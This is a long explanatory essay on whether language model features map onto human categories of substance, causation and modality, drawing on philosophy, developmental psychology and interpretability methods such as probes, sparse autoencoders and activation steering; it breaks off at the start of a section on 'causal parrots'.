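# Testing whether language model representations map onto human categories of substance, causality and modality

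## The three categories and how a model is tested for them

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers choose how the network learns, but they have to find out afterwards what it has learned. The field that tries to do this is called interpretability. One line of work looks inside models for the distinctions between things and their properties, between causes and effects, and between what can happen and what cannot. Philosophers since Aristotle have called these very general distinctions categories.

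*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrases "chilling a drink using snow" and "chilling a drink using fire" to explain its experiments. People regard the first as merely unusual and the second as impossible. Experiments can test fairly directly whether a language model distinguishes the two in the same way. It is harder to test whether a model that does so has the category of the impossible, because it could tell the phrases apart without anything like a notion of impossibility. For example, it might rely on vocabulary, since texts about cold drinks share more of it with texts about snow than with texts about fire. Whether the model has the category also depends on what it is to have a category, and on which category people have in mind when they use the word "impossible".

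### Aristotle's list and Kant's table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Categories* (2004) defines a system of categories as a complete list of the highest kinds. Interest in such lists goes back to Aristotle, who named ten: substance (a man, a horse), quantity (four-foot), quality (white), relation (double), place (in the Lyceum), date (yesterday), posture (is sitting), state (has shoes on), action (cutting) and passion, meaning being acted on (being cut). Individual substances have a certain priority because everything else on the list depends on them; without substances such as men and horses, nothing could be white or four-foot. On a well-known reading by the scholar J. L. Ackrill, Aristotle reached his list by noticing that different questions, such as "what is it?" and "how much?", take different sorts of answer. On this reading, he used language as a clue to kinds of things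 rather than kinds of words.

Kant, by contrast, denied that people have access to how things divide in themselves, and looked for the concepts that anyone must use to think about objects at all. He started from logic, sorting judgements by their quantity, quality, relation and modality. He found three forms under each heading and derived one concept from each form, which gave him a table of twelve. The distinctions that researchers now look for in models are all in the second half of that table. The concepts under relation are substance and accident (an accident is a property that a thing happens to have), cause and effect, and reciprocity. Those under modality are possibility, existence and necessity.

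This disagreement affects what a test on a model could show. If categories are divisions in the world, a model can get them right or wrong, but if they are forms of human thought, a model can at most share them. The experiments do not have to settle the matter because Lepori and colleagues compare models with the labels that experts and ordinary participants give to sentences. This approach is close to what the philosopher Brian Carr calls categorial descriptivism, which describes the structure the world would have according to our thought and language, without taking a position on whether the world really has it.

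Experimenters now use a test that closely resembles one from the same tradition. Edmund Husserl looked for differences of category by swapping one word for another and checking whether the result was nonsense, and Gilbert Ryle later developed the idea. For example, replacing "table" with "Thursday" in "a round table" leaves a phrase that no longer describes anything. Lepori and colleagues include the phrase "chilling a drink using yesterday", which fails in much the same way. It has a date (Aristotle's own example of one) where there should be something that can chill a drink. Linguists call such a requirement a selectional restriction, which is a condition that a verb places on its arguments, such as that the buyer in a purchase be animate.

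### What each name covers

"Substance" is the most troublesome of the three names. In everyday English it means stuff, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this use has drifted away from the philosophical ones. The 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substance* (2004) lists at least six overlapping ideas behind the term, four of which bear on the experiments. A substance may be something that has properties but is not itself a property of anything. Fido, for example, is fat and brown, but nothing has Fido as a property. It may be something that persists through change, as Fido does when he goes from hot to cold. It may be a kind of thing, such as dog, which Aristotle called a secondary substance to distinguish it from the individual Fido. Or it may be a kind of stuff, such as water or copper. Kant's tradition adds that substances are the enduring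 particulars that people can find again and use to orient themselves in space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2024 revision reduces the more specific sense of the term to individual objects, which philosophers explain either as bearers of properties or as what lasts through change.

Whether a word names a substance depends on which notion of substance is meant. A feature that separated "dog" from "brown" would track bearers of properties. One that separated "dog" from "water" would track objects as opposed to stuff, though both words name substances in some sense. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle considers individuals better candidates for substance than stuff, but he gives little argument for this. Grammar does not reliably identify substances either. "Dog" and "brown thing" both take an article and a plural, but only "dog" names the kind of thing Fido is, and Aristotle's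 criteria for individual substances do not explain why. An experimenter who reports a "substance feature" therefore still has to specify which contrast the experiment's sentences drew.

Causation poses a different problem, because the competing notions of it agree on most cases. In his 2004 chapter *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes dependence from production. Event e depends on a distinct event c if both occurred and e would not have occurred without c. Production is what people mean when they say that c brought e about, and Hall finds it much harder to define. An example he takes from Jonathan Bennett shows the difference. Heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and in June lightning sets a forest on fire. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no June fire. The June fire therefore depends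 on the April rain, but the rain did not produce it; the lightning did, together with the dry wood and the oxygen.

Hall argues for keeping both notions because people hold five beliefs about causation that cannot all be true of one relation. Three fit production: a cause of a cause is a cause; causes reach their effects through an unbroken chain of events in space and time; and whether a process is causal depends on its own character and the laws of nature, whatever goes on around it. The other two fit dependence: dependence is enough for causation, and an omission, an event's failing to happen, can be a cause. Michael Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, replies that there is a single causal reality and two levels of talk about it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews six families of account, from regularities to interventions and mechanisms, and finds that none fully analyses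 causation in other terms.

Two of Hall's side remarks matter for testing models. First, he sets aside statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", which relate types of event rather than single events. Such statements are common in writing about causes. A model that had learned that heavy rain puts fires out might answer that the April rain was not a cause of the June fire, and this would not be evidence that it lacks the notion of dependence. The second remark concerns two events, c and e, that share a cause a. One can reason that if c had not happened, a would not have happened, and so neither would e. This makes c look like a cause of e when it is not, so an account of dependence has to block the inference. Two effects of one cause may appear together in text as regularly as a cause and its effect do, so a learner that relied only on co-occurrence would have no way to block the inference.

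Modality is the broadest of the three categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot be the case, each true for a different reason. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* calls these constraints logical, nomic (or physical) and epistemic, and adds a deontic kind, which comes from moral obligations. Philosophers often describe modality using possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. A proposition is possible if it is true in at least one world and necessary if it is true in all of them. The kinds of modality differ in which worlds count. Logical modality counts the worlds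 that logic allows, physical modality those that the laws of nature allow, and epistemic modality those that the evidence has not ruled out. A proposition can therefore be possible in one sense and impossible in another. Before chemists knew gold's atomic number, the evidence left open that it was 78, although on a widely held view it could not have been anything but 79.

Lepori and colleagues use four modal categories. Probable events are possible and commonplace, such as chilling a drink using ice. Improbable events are possible but not commonplace, such as chilling a drink using snow. Impossible events, such as chilling a drink using fire, violate a known law of nature but might happen in a world with other laws, so "impossible" here means physically impossible. Inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, contain a basic semantic or conceptual error, so nobody can evaluate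 them for any world. The distinction between probable and improbable is not modal in the philosophers' sense, since both kinds of event are possible. The label "impossible" fits the fire example only on its ordinary reading, because the gas refrigerators in some camper vans run on a flame and so, in a sense, chill drinks using fire.

### How psychologists test people

Psychologists test for these categories in children who cannot yet talk about them. For objects and stuff, they watch how well infants keep track of what they see. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* reviews evidence that infants under a year old, like adults, track stuff less well than objects and are worse at judging how much of it there is. Somewhat older children show the distinction in how they extend a new name. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's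 Exploration of Solid Objects* describes how children who hear a name for a solid thing apply it to other things of the same shape, while those who hear a name for something like oatmeal learn to go by the material. This second habit comes later and is fragile. Children went by material in one experiment, where the matching item shared both material and colour with the sample, but not in later work, where it shared only the material.

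In the classic display for causation, a black square moves across a screen at constant speed until it touches a red square and stops. The red square immediately moves off at the same speed in the same direction. The psychologist Albert Michotte, who published his studies of the display in 1946, found that observers report that the black square made the red one move, rather than reporting two separate motions. In Hall's terms, they see production. Researchers compare this "launching" display with controls that have a pause or a gap between the squares, which *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* treats as non-causal. Infants of about six months respond differently to launches and to non-causal controls.

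Michotte's other findings are less certain, since in many of his experiments the only observers were himself and two colleagues. White (2025), in *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality*, replicated 14 of the experiments with 100 students and confirmed some results but not others. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that the causal impression disappears with short delays, whereas White's results on delay differed from Michotte's. White also points out that the impression is wrong as physics. Colliding bodies exert equal and opposite forces, so the red square stops the black one as much as the black one moves the red, but people don't see it that way. The human category of cause, at least as perception delivers it, therefore contains mistakes, and a model that represented mechanics perfectly would not match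 it.

Psychologists test the category of possibility by asking people what could happen. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked four- to seven-year-olds whether various events could happen, whether they had ever happened, and whether claims about them could be true. The children mostly answered no to all three questions for merely improbable events, and often answered no for immoral ones. Adults judge possibility differently, so whatever category children have changes as they grow up.

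The models that Lepori and colleagues studied read only text, so an experimenter cannot show them coloured squares or watch where they look. But unlike with an infant, the experimenter can inspect every number the model computes and change any of them.

### Hidden states, and how to read and change them

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. This list is the hidden state, h, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line through that space along which some property of the text varies. Lepori and colleagues represent each sentence by the h at its final full stop, by which point the model has processed every word.

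People looked for information in such lists long before today's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions 1991 work in which Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. The survey places the heyday of one tool, the probe, between 2016 and 2019.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. It computes

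p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number b shifts the threshold. The sigmoid converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, so p serves as the probability that the sentence is, say, impossible. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for sentences labeled "impossible" and low for the rest. The probe is then scored on sentences that were not used in training, preferably about a different subject, because a probe trained only on impossible sentences about baking may have learned to detect words like "freezer" rather than impossibility.

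The difference vector is cruder and needs no training. The researcher collects minimal pairs, that is, pairs of sentences alike except for the change that alters the category. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" make such a pair, the first impossible and the second inconceivable. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the two members, the vector is

v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻).

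Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers each, and that two pairs gave the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Averaging these gives v = (2, 0), which keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels what is peculiar to each. To classify a new pair, the researcher computes h·v for the hidden state h of each sentence and compares the products. With hidden states (1.5, 4) and (0.5, 6), the products are 3 and 1, so the first sentence goes on the plus side.

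Lepori and colleagues compute one vector for each of the six pairs of their four categories. They choose the layer for each vector by five-fold cross-validation. They hold back a fifth of the sentence pairs, build v from the rest, score it on the held-back fifth, and repeat this for each fifth. They compare the results with simpler baselines. One picks the sentence to which the model assigns higher probability, and others use random directions or the directions along which hidden states vary most in ordinary text. The baselines are needed because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. The procedure only ranks two sentences against each other, so it doesn't test whether v can identify a single sentence as impossible.

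Probes and difference vectors both start from a category that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states out of a long list of features, f, only a few of which are active at a time. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|. The first term rewards a faithful copy and the second penalises activity in f, with λ setting the balance. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers then read through the texts on which a feature is active and try to work out what it tracks. If some feature turned out to be active for impossible events and little else, that would be more striking than a successful probe, since nobody had told the autoencoder to look for impossibility. But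 the method has its own troubles. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, features that split or absorb their neighbours, and features that change when someone repeats the training from another random starting point.

All of these tools leave the model to run undisturbed. Others change h partway through the computation, and the researcher looks at what happens to the output. Erasure removes chosen directions:

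h′ = h − VVᵀh.

The columns of V are the directions to remove, and they are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Vᵀh measures how far h extends along each direction, multiplying by V turns these measurements back into a vector, and the subtraction removes that vector from h. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, Vᵀh′ = Vᵀh − Vᵀh = 0, so h′ has no component along those directions. In the toy example the single direction is (1, 0), so (1.5, 4) and (0.5, 6) become (0, 4) and (0, 6), and v no longer separates them. If the model no longer distinguishes fire from snow after the erasure, the removed direction probably contributed to that distinction.

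Steering adds a direction instead:

h′ = h + αv.

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is along v or against it. If v points from impossible to improbable and the model relies on this direction, adding enough of v while the model processes the fire phrase should make it continue the text as though the drink got cold.

Activation patching does without a direction altogether. The researcher runs the model on the snow phrase and stores its hidden state at some layer and token, then runs it on the fire phrase and puts the stored state in place of the one computed there. If the output moves towards what the model gives for snow, then some of what makes the difference passes through that spot. Let m be some measure of the output, for instance the probability of "yes" after the question whether this would work. A common score is the share of the gap that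 the patch closes,

(m_patched − m_fire) / (m_snow − m_fire),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it makes the fire run come out like the snow run. By repeating this over many layers and components, researchers can narrow the search to a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour.

### What it is for a feature to map onto a category

The claim that a model feature maps onto the category of the impossible may mean several things, each requiring different evidence.

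One possible claim is that the category can be read from the hidden state, meaning that a probe or a difference vector sorts new sentences correctly and does so better than the baselines. This claim is the easiest to establish, but it implies little else about the model. Probing research has found many kinds of information in networks, and Barez and colleagues urge care over what conclusions the presence of information can support. A hidden state holds a great deal of information about a text, and a probe cannot show whether the model uses all of it.

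A researcher may also claim that the model uses the information read from its representations. Only an intervention can support this claim, and it has to change the output in the way the claim predicts. If erasing a supposed direction for impossibility makes the model produce gibberish, the direction mattered for something, but not obviously for impossibility. The evidence is much stronger if the model still writes fluently but now recommends a bonfire for cooling lemonade.

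Finally, the claim may be that the feature does in the model what the category does in people. The feature would then have to sort cases as people do, including the hard ones. Lepori and colleagues test for this by trying to predict, from a sentence's position along their vectors, what share of human participants will give it each label. But people also draw inferences from categories. Someone who thinks an event is impossible also concludes that it has never happened, that a witness who reports it is mistaken, and that a plan that requires it will fail. Someone who understands that the June fire depended on the April rain expects no June fire in a dry spring. Someone who thinks Fido is a substance expects the same dog to come back from the bath. A feature that sorted sentences perfectly but played no part in such inferences would be an odd candidate for the human category.

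A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a direction might track how often the words of a phrase occur together. A probe could detect it, and a model trained to predict words would probably use it. It might even put snow and fire in the right order. But it would group "pigs fly" with ordinary events, because the phrase is common even though the event doesn't happen.

Testing whether a model matches the human category also requires choosing which humans to compare it with. A model that classified improbable events as impossible would match adults poorly but would match the children whom Pabla and colleagues questioned fairly well.

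## The view that models acquire the categories

Some philosophers and interpretability researchers expect language models to pick up human concepts without being taught them. The acquisition view extends this to very general concepts, holding that training on text gives a model features that count as the human categories of substance, cause and possibility, or as close counterparts of them. Its defenders have mostly argued about narrower subjects, such as bridges, board games and arithmetic, so it is unclear how far their arguments apply to these general categories.

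### The argument from prediction

The argument starts from the fact that models are trained to predict the next token. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and incurs a penalty of −log₂ p. The penalty is 1 bit if p is one half and 3 bits if p is one eighth. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to reduce these penalties.

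The world has structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility, so a system has structure if a description of the process behind it is shorter than a record of what it does. For a pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of positions. Text has some of this structure because people write about the world. In stories, a dog usually stays the same dog from page to page, and a drink usually gets cold only if something has cooled it.

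A model that encodes such regularities can predict text more cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every story about chilling a drink ends with either "cold" or "warm". Nine in ten end with "cold" if the method works, as ice and snow do, and one in ten if it doesn't, as with fire. Both sorts of story are equally common. A model that can't tell the methods apart does best by giving each ending a probability of one half, which costs it 1 bit per story. A model that can tell them apart pays on average

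−0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A stored list of methods and their usual endings would work as well for familiar methods, but the list grows with every method and has no entry for one that nobody has written about. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) likewise argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that physics textbooks are easier to predict for a model with some internal grasp of physics. On this view, training rewards efficient prediction and so favours models that encode things, causes and constraints over models that store sequences of words.

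Few people would deny that text inherits structure from the world, and the saving from a more compact encoding follows from arithmetic. The claim that training finds this encoding is empirical, because a vast lookup table or a large collection of heuristics would also reduce the training loss.

Some of the best evidence for this step comes from small networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers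 examined the network's weights and found that it now converted each number into an angle and added the angles. However, this happened only when they penalised the network for the sum of its squared weights as well as for its errors, which discourages it from storing many memorised answers. It is less clear that large models face the same pressure. Beckmann and Queloz point out that little limits how many mechanisms a large language model develops, so it can keep its memorised answers alongside anything more general.

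Shai and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly. They trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the networks' internal states came to encode how likely each hidden condition was, given the sequence so far. The states also encoded information about tokens beyond the next one. So a network that sees only symbols can learn about what produces them, at least when the process is simple and the experimenters control it.

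Even where training finds structure, it may not be the structure that people find. Beckmann and Queloz note that a model will never learn a distinction that never helps it predict a token. In the drinks example, it helps to know which methods work, but not why the others fail. Fire fails because of a law of nature and a refrigerator may fail because of a power cut, but the story ends with "warm" either way. Nothing in the example would lead a model to distinguish methods that are physically impossible from those that merely failed. Other texts might, such as those that explain why something could never have worked, but whether there are enough of them is again an empirical question.

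### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections and sort it into three tiers by what it connects. Conceptual understanding connects the different manifestations of one thing or property. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and tracks facts as they change. Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule, as when the network replaced memorised sums with a method for adding.

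The lowest tier matters most for the categories, because a direction in the space of hidden states can be enough to reach it. The main example is a sparse autoencoder feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge appeared in the input. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz count this as a functional analogue of conceptual understanding because the feature does one of the main jobs of a concept, registering that very different presentations are of the same thing, and because the model's output depends on the feature.

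A bridge is a single object, though, and a category can cover things that share no part, name or look. Another feature from the same study is closer to a category. It was active for trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, so it seems to track transit infrastructure in general. A similar feature for modality would be active for impossible events, such as baking a cake in a freezer or chilling a drink with fire, but not for possible ones, such as chilling a drink with snow.

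For the middle tier, Beckmann and Queloz cite Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Players turn over each other's discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are now black. The model still produced legal moves, even when the researchers excluded a quarter of the possible games from training and tested it on those. Li and colleagues could also read the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's hidden states, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, but only with non-linear probes, which can do more computation of their own than linear ones.

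One could still object that a well-informed classifier could locate jet streams in a climate model's dynamics, yet nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply with two later findings. Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes do work if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". And when either team edited the board representation in the model's hidden states, the model made moves that were legal only on the edited board.

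The reply is convincing for Othello, but that game has a small board, fixed rules and no hidden information. Beckmann and Queloz warn against extending the result to the open-ended world. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had classified the discs differently from the model, so a failed search for "impossible" or "substance" would not prove that a model lacks such a category.

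### What theories of representation require

Goldstein and Levinstein ask the more basic question of whether a model's internal states represent the world at all. They check the models against each of the main philosophical theories of representation.

- *Informational theories* require a state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire. Successful probes show that hidden states carry such information.
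- *Causal theories* in the tradition of the philosopher Jerry Fodor require the state to help produce the system's behaviour, as the edited Othello boards did.
- *Structural theories* require relations among the states to mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, examples pairing shades of red with numerical colour values, and it could then work out values for blues.
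- *Teleosemantic theories* require a process of selection to have given the state the function of tracking something. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, since it keeps the weights that reduce the penalty.

Fodor also required that representations interact in the ways familiar from ordinary reasoning. On this requirement, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study that concerns both kinds and causes. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about, for instance, a bundle of cloth on a stick, and asked whether the object was a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to the object's physical structure and to how someone used it than to why its maker had made it. This fits the idea that GPT-4 has a causal model in which an object's history matters mostly through its present structure. But Musker and Pavlick did not draw that conclusion, because they had examined only the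 model's answers and not its internal workings.

A common objection is that a text-only model has no contact with cats, only with the word "cat". Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the model. They add that a thing doesn't have to cause its representation. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though a drop in pressure, not the storm, causes the reading.

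The barometer example answers the objection but raises a problem for the acquisition view. If a state can represent a storm by tracking something that merely correlates with storms, then a state that tracks the odd wording people use for impossible events might count as representing impossibility. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that systems can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. Their argument makes it hard to maintain that models represent nothing, but experiments on impossibility are needed to determine whether a model represents that category in particular.

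### Whether networks converge on one picture of the world

If the categories are divisions in the world, one might expect networks trained in quite different ways to find the same ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even between models of text and models of images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts their picture, so that images, text and brain activity are all projections of a single underlying reality.

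One of their measures compares nearest neighbours among n captioned pictures. For each picture, they list the k other pictures nearest to it in the vision model's space, and for its caption, the k other captions nearest to it in the language model's space. The score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) by chance, which is 1 per cent for k = 10 and n = 1,001. Huh and colleagues found that better models had higher scores. They also tried CKA, which compares all the items at once, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that they reported only a "very weak trend" with it.

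*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make models look alike. Measures such as CKA give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows roughly with d/n, where d is the length of the hidden state and n is the number of items compared. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more layers. The paper corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of the items many times, recomputing the reported score each time, and counting only similarity above the shuffled scores. The convergence on global measures then largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The paper calls its revised claim the Aristotelian representation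 hypothesis, after Aristotle's treatment of relation, the fourth category on his list.

Later work has not settled the matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that a language model and a vision model are still much less alike than two models of the same kind. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies that used different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

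The surviving agreement on neighbours supports the idea that training on different data can lead to similar results, but it is weak evidence about the categories. "Baking a cake inside a freezer" and "chilling a drink using fire" belong to the same modal category, but their nearest neighbours are probably sentences about cakes and sentences about drinks. Two networks could have all those neighbours in common without either of them separating the impossible from the possible. Captioned photographs are also a poor test of modality, since a camera records only what happened. Extending the argument to human categories requires the further assumption that human brains converge on similar representations too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* turns this assumption into the testable prediction that whatever makes models more like one another should also make them more like recorded brain activity.

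### Learning a category and being taught it

The acquisition view is that models learn the categories by predicting text, without being taught them. If an engineer trained a network on sentences labelled "possible" and "impossible" until it sorted them well, this would show that a network can represent the distinction, but not that it learns the distinction from text alone.

The same worry applies to probes, because a probe also learns from labels. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a sufficiently powerful probe on Othello-GPT might read the list of moves from the hidden state, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the board itself. Researchers would then attribute the probe's knowledge to the model. A linear probe can compute far less, which is one reason Nanda's result strengthened the case.

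People might also learn concepts from models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts that a machine has from those that people have. Good explanations might help people understand some of the concepts that only the machine has, while others, which they call alien concepts, might stay beyond anyone's understanding. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism says that people could come to understand everything important to a model's behaviour or, in a weaker form, most of it. They offer it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. Even if it is true, a model might have no category of the impossible and divide events in an unfamiliar way that people could learn to follow. The acquisition view requires that models and people already share the categories.

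### From a detector to a concept

A toad has states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved them because they help toads catch flies. These states carry information, affect behaviour and have a function, so they meet several of the conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, but few people would say that the toad has the concept of a fly. Similarly, a feature that was active for impossible events and affected a language model's output might detect those events without the model having the concept of impossibility.

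Beckmann and Queloz accept that having a concept takes more than detection. One requirement is that a concept can be misapplied. They argue that features meet it, since training gives a feature the function of representing something, and activity in response to anything else is then an error. Another requirement is that a concept must connect to others, as nobody grasps "bachelor" without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried". Later layers of a model seem to supply such connections, for example by adding "mammal" and "furry" once "cat" is active. A feature for impossibility would likewise have to support the inferences that people draw from the category.

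But models often mix such mechanisms with much cruder ones, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of a syllogism, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. As a result, the model more readily accepts a valid argument that apples are fruits than a valid argument that some apples are institutions. This bears on modality because the conclusion of a valid argument must be true if the premises are. People also lean on what they already believe, but Beckmann and Queloz think people have a distinctive ability to notice this and override it.

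A detector for a property may be part of a concept of that property, but it is not enough on its own. The defenders' examples show that models can have features that unite varied cases, affect behaviour and connect to other features. But these examples involve bridges, cats and board games, so substance, causality and modality each need separate evidence.

### What the view predicts

If a model has the human category of the impossible, a direction that researchers find in its representations using one kind of impossible event should also identify other kinds. People judge it impossible for fire to chill a drink and for someone to walk through a solid wall, although the two events involve different laws and share almost no vocabulary.

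The direction should also be independent of how probable a sentence is, so that a familiar phrase such as "pigs fly" still counts as impossible. If an experimenter chooses possible and impossible sentences to which the model assigns equal probability, the direction should still separate them.

People's judgements are graded, so the feature should be too. If people are split on whether an event is "improbable" or "impossible", the event should lie between the clear cases along the feature's direction. Lepori and colleagues can check this with their modal difference vectors.

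Finally, changing the feature should change the model's answer to "is this possible?" and related behaviour, such as whether it treats a witness's account as true, without making its spelling or arithmetic worse.

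## The view that the features track word patterns

On the word-pattern view, a feature that seems to track things, causes or possibilities tracks the wording that usually goes with them. People write about causes and about impossible events in characteristic ways, and a model that learns to predict words will pick up these patterns whether or not it picks up anything else. A probe could then sort sentences correctly by detecting their wording, even if the model doesn't represent the categories. Critics have similarly suspected that Aristotle's list of categories reflects patterns in language rather than kinds of things.

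### Greek grammar and Aristotle's list

In a 1958 article, later included in *Problèmes de linguistique générale*, the linguist Émile Benveniste argued that Aristotle set out to list what can be true of a thing and ended up listing the word classes of Greek. Six of Aristotle's ten categories match nouns and related forms. Substance matches nouns, quantity and quality match a pair of adjectives that Greek speakers had long used together, relation matches comparatives such as "greater", and place and time match adverbs. The other four match verb forms; for example, action and passion match the active and passive voices ("cuts", "is cut").

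Posture and state are the most interesting part of the argument, because commentators had struggled to explain why Aristotle included them. Gomperz supposed that Aristotle pictured a man standing in the Lyceum and worked through every question one could ask about him. That would make "is sitting" and "has shoes on" afterthoughts, yet Aristotle lists them before action and passion. Benveniste instead explained both categories by Greek grammar. Besides the active and passive, Greek verbs have a middle voice, which is more basic than the passive, and Aristotle's examples of posture are verbs that exist only in the middle. His examples of state are in the perfect, a form that stands apart from the Greek tenses and can describe the condition someone is in. In Benveniste's view, Aristotle unconsciously required each kind of predicate to have its own form of expression, so he was bound to find the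 forms of his own language.

Benveniste compared Greek with Ewe, a language of Togo, which uses roughly five verbs where Greek uses "to be". One expresses identity, and another expresses existence or location. A third, which otherwise means "make", combines with "sand" to mean "be sandy". A fourth is used for holding an office, such as being king, and a fifth for certain conditions, such as being thin. Nothing in Ewe grammar connects the five, so Benveniste expected an Ewe metaphysics to treat "being" quite differently.

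Watbled (2005), in *Les catégories d'Aristote*, calls this argument ad hoc, because Greek grammar would have supported other lists equally well. Greek nouns and adjectives share their case endings, so a thinker led by grammar might have merged substance with quality. The word Aristotle uses for passion, *paskhein*, is not passive in form. The category of relation includes words from different classes, such as "greater", "master" and "know". Aristotle also noted that Greek lacked some words, such as one like "ruddered" for what a boat is in relation to its rudder. Watbled adds that many languages have the same word classes, so someone reasoning like Aristotle in English or French would have arrived at much the same list.

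According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Categories*, scholars still debate whether Aristotle followed any systematic procedure. Scholars also disagree about what Benveniste meant. *A interpretação de Benveniste sobre as Categorias de Aristóteles* (2017) contrasts those who take him for a linguistic determinist with others who think he was making a point about grammar.

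Watbled's replies weaken the case against Aristotle, but the one about shared word classes strengthens the case against language models, because if most languages mark similar distinctions, those marks appear throughout a model's training text. The reply about relation better supports the acquisition view. Nobody can recognise the members of that category by their grammar, so if a probe trained on comparatives also picked out "master" and "slave", it would have detected more than a grammatical form.

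### Traces in the text

English marks all three categories with particular words and grammar. Writers put "many" before words for objects, such as "dogs", and "much" before words for stuff, such as "water". They introduce causes with "because" and use causative verbs, as in "the sun melted the ice". They express possibility and necessity with modal auxiliaries such as "might" and "must". A model has to track these forms to predict words well, since "water" is far more likely than "dogs" after "much". Its hidden states will therefore encode them, and a probe meant to separate objects from stuff can score well by detecting the grammar.

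Grammar can't be the whole explanation, though. "Chilling a drink using snow" and "chilling a drink using fire" have the same grammar and contain no modal verb. On the word-pattern view, any difference in the features must therefore come from vocabulary. Words for chilling occur more often near "snow" than near "fire".

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) apply this kind of reasoning to causality. They argue that language models "cannot be causal", even when they answer causal questions correctly.

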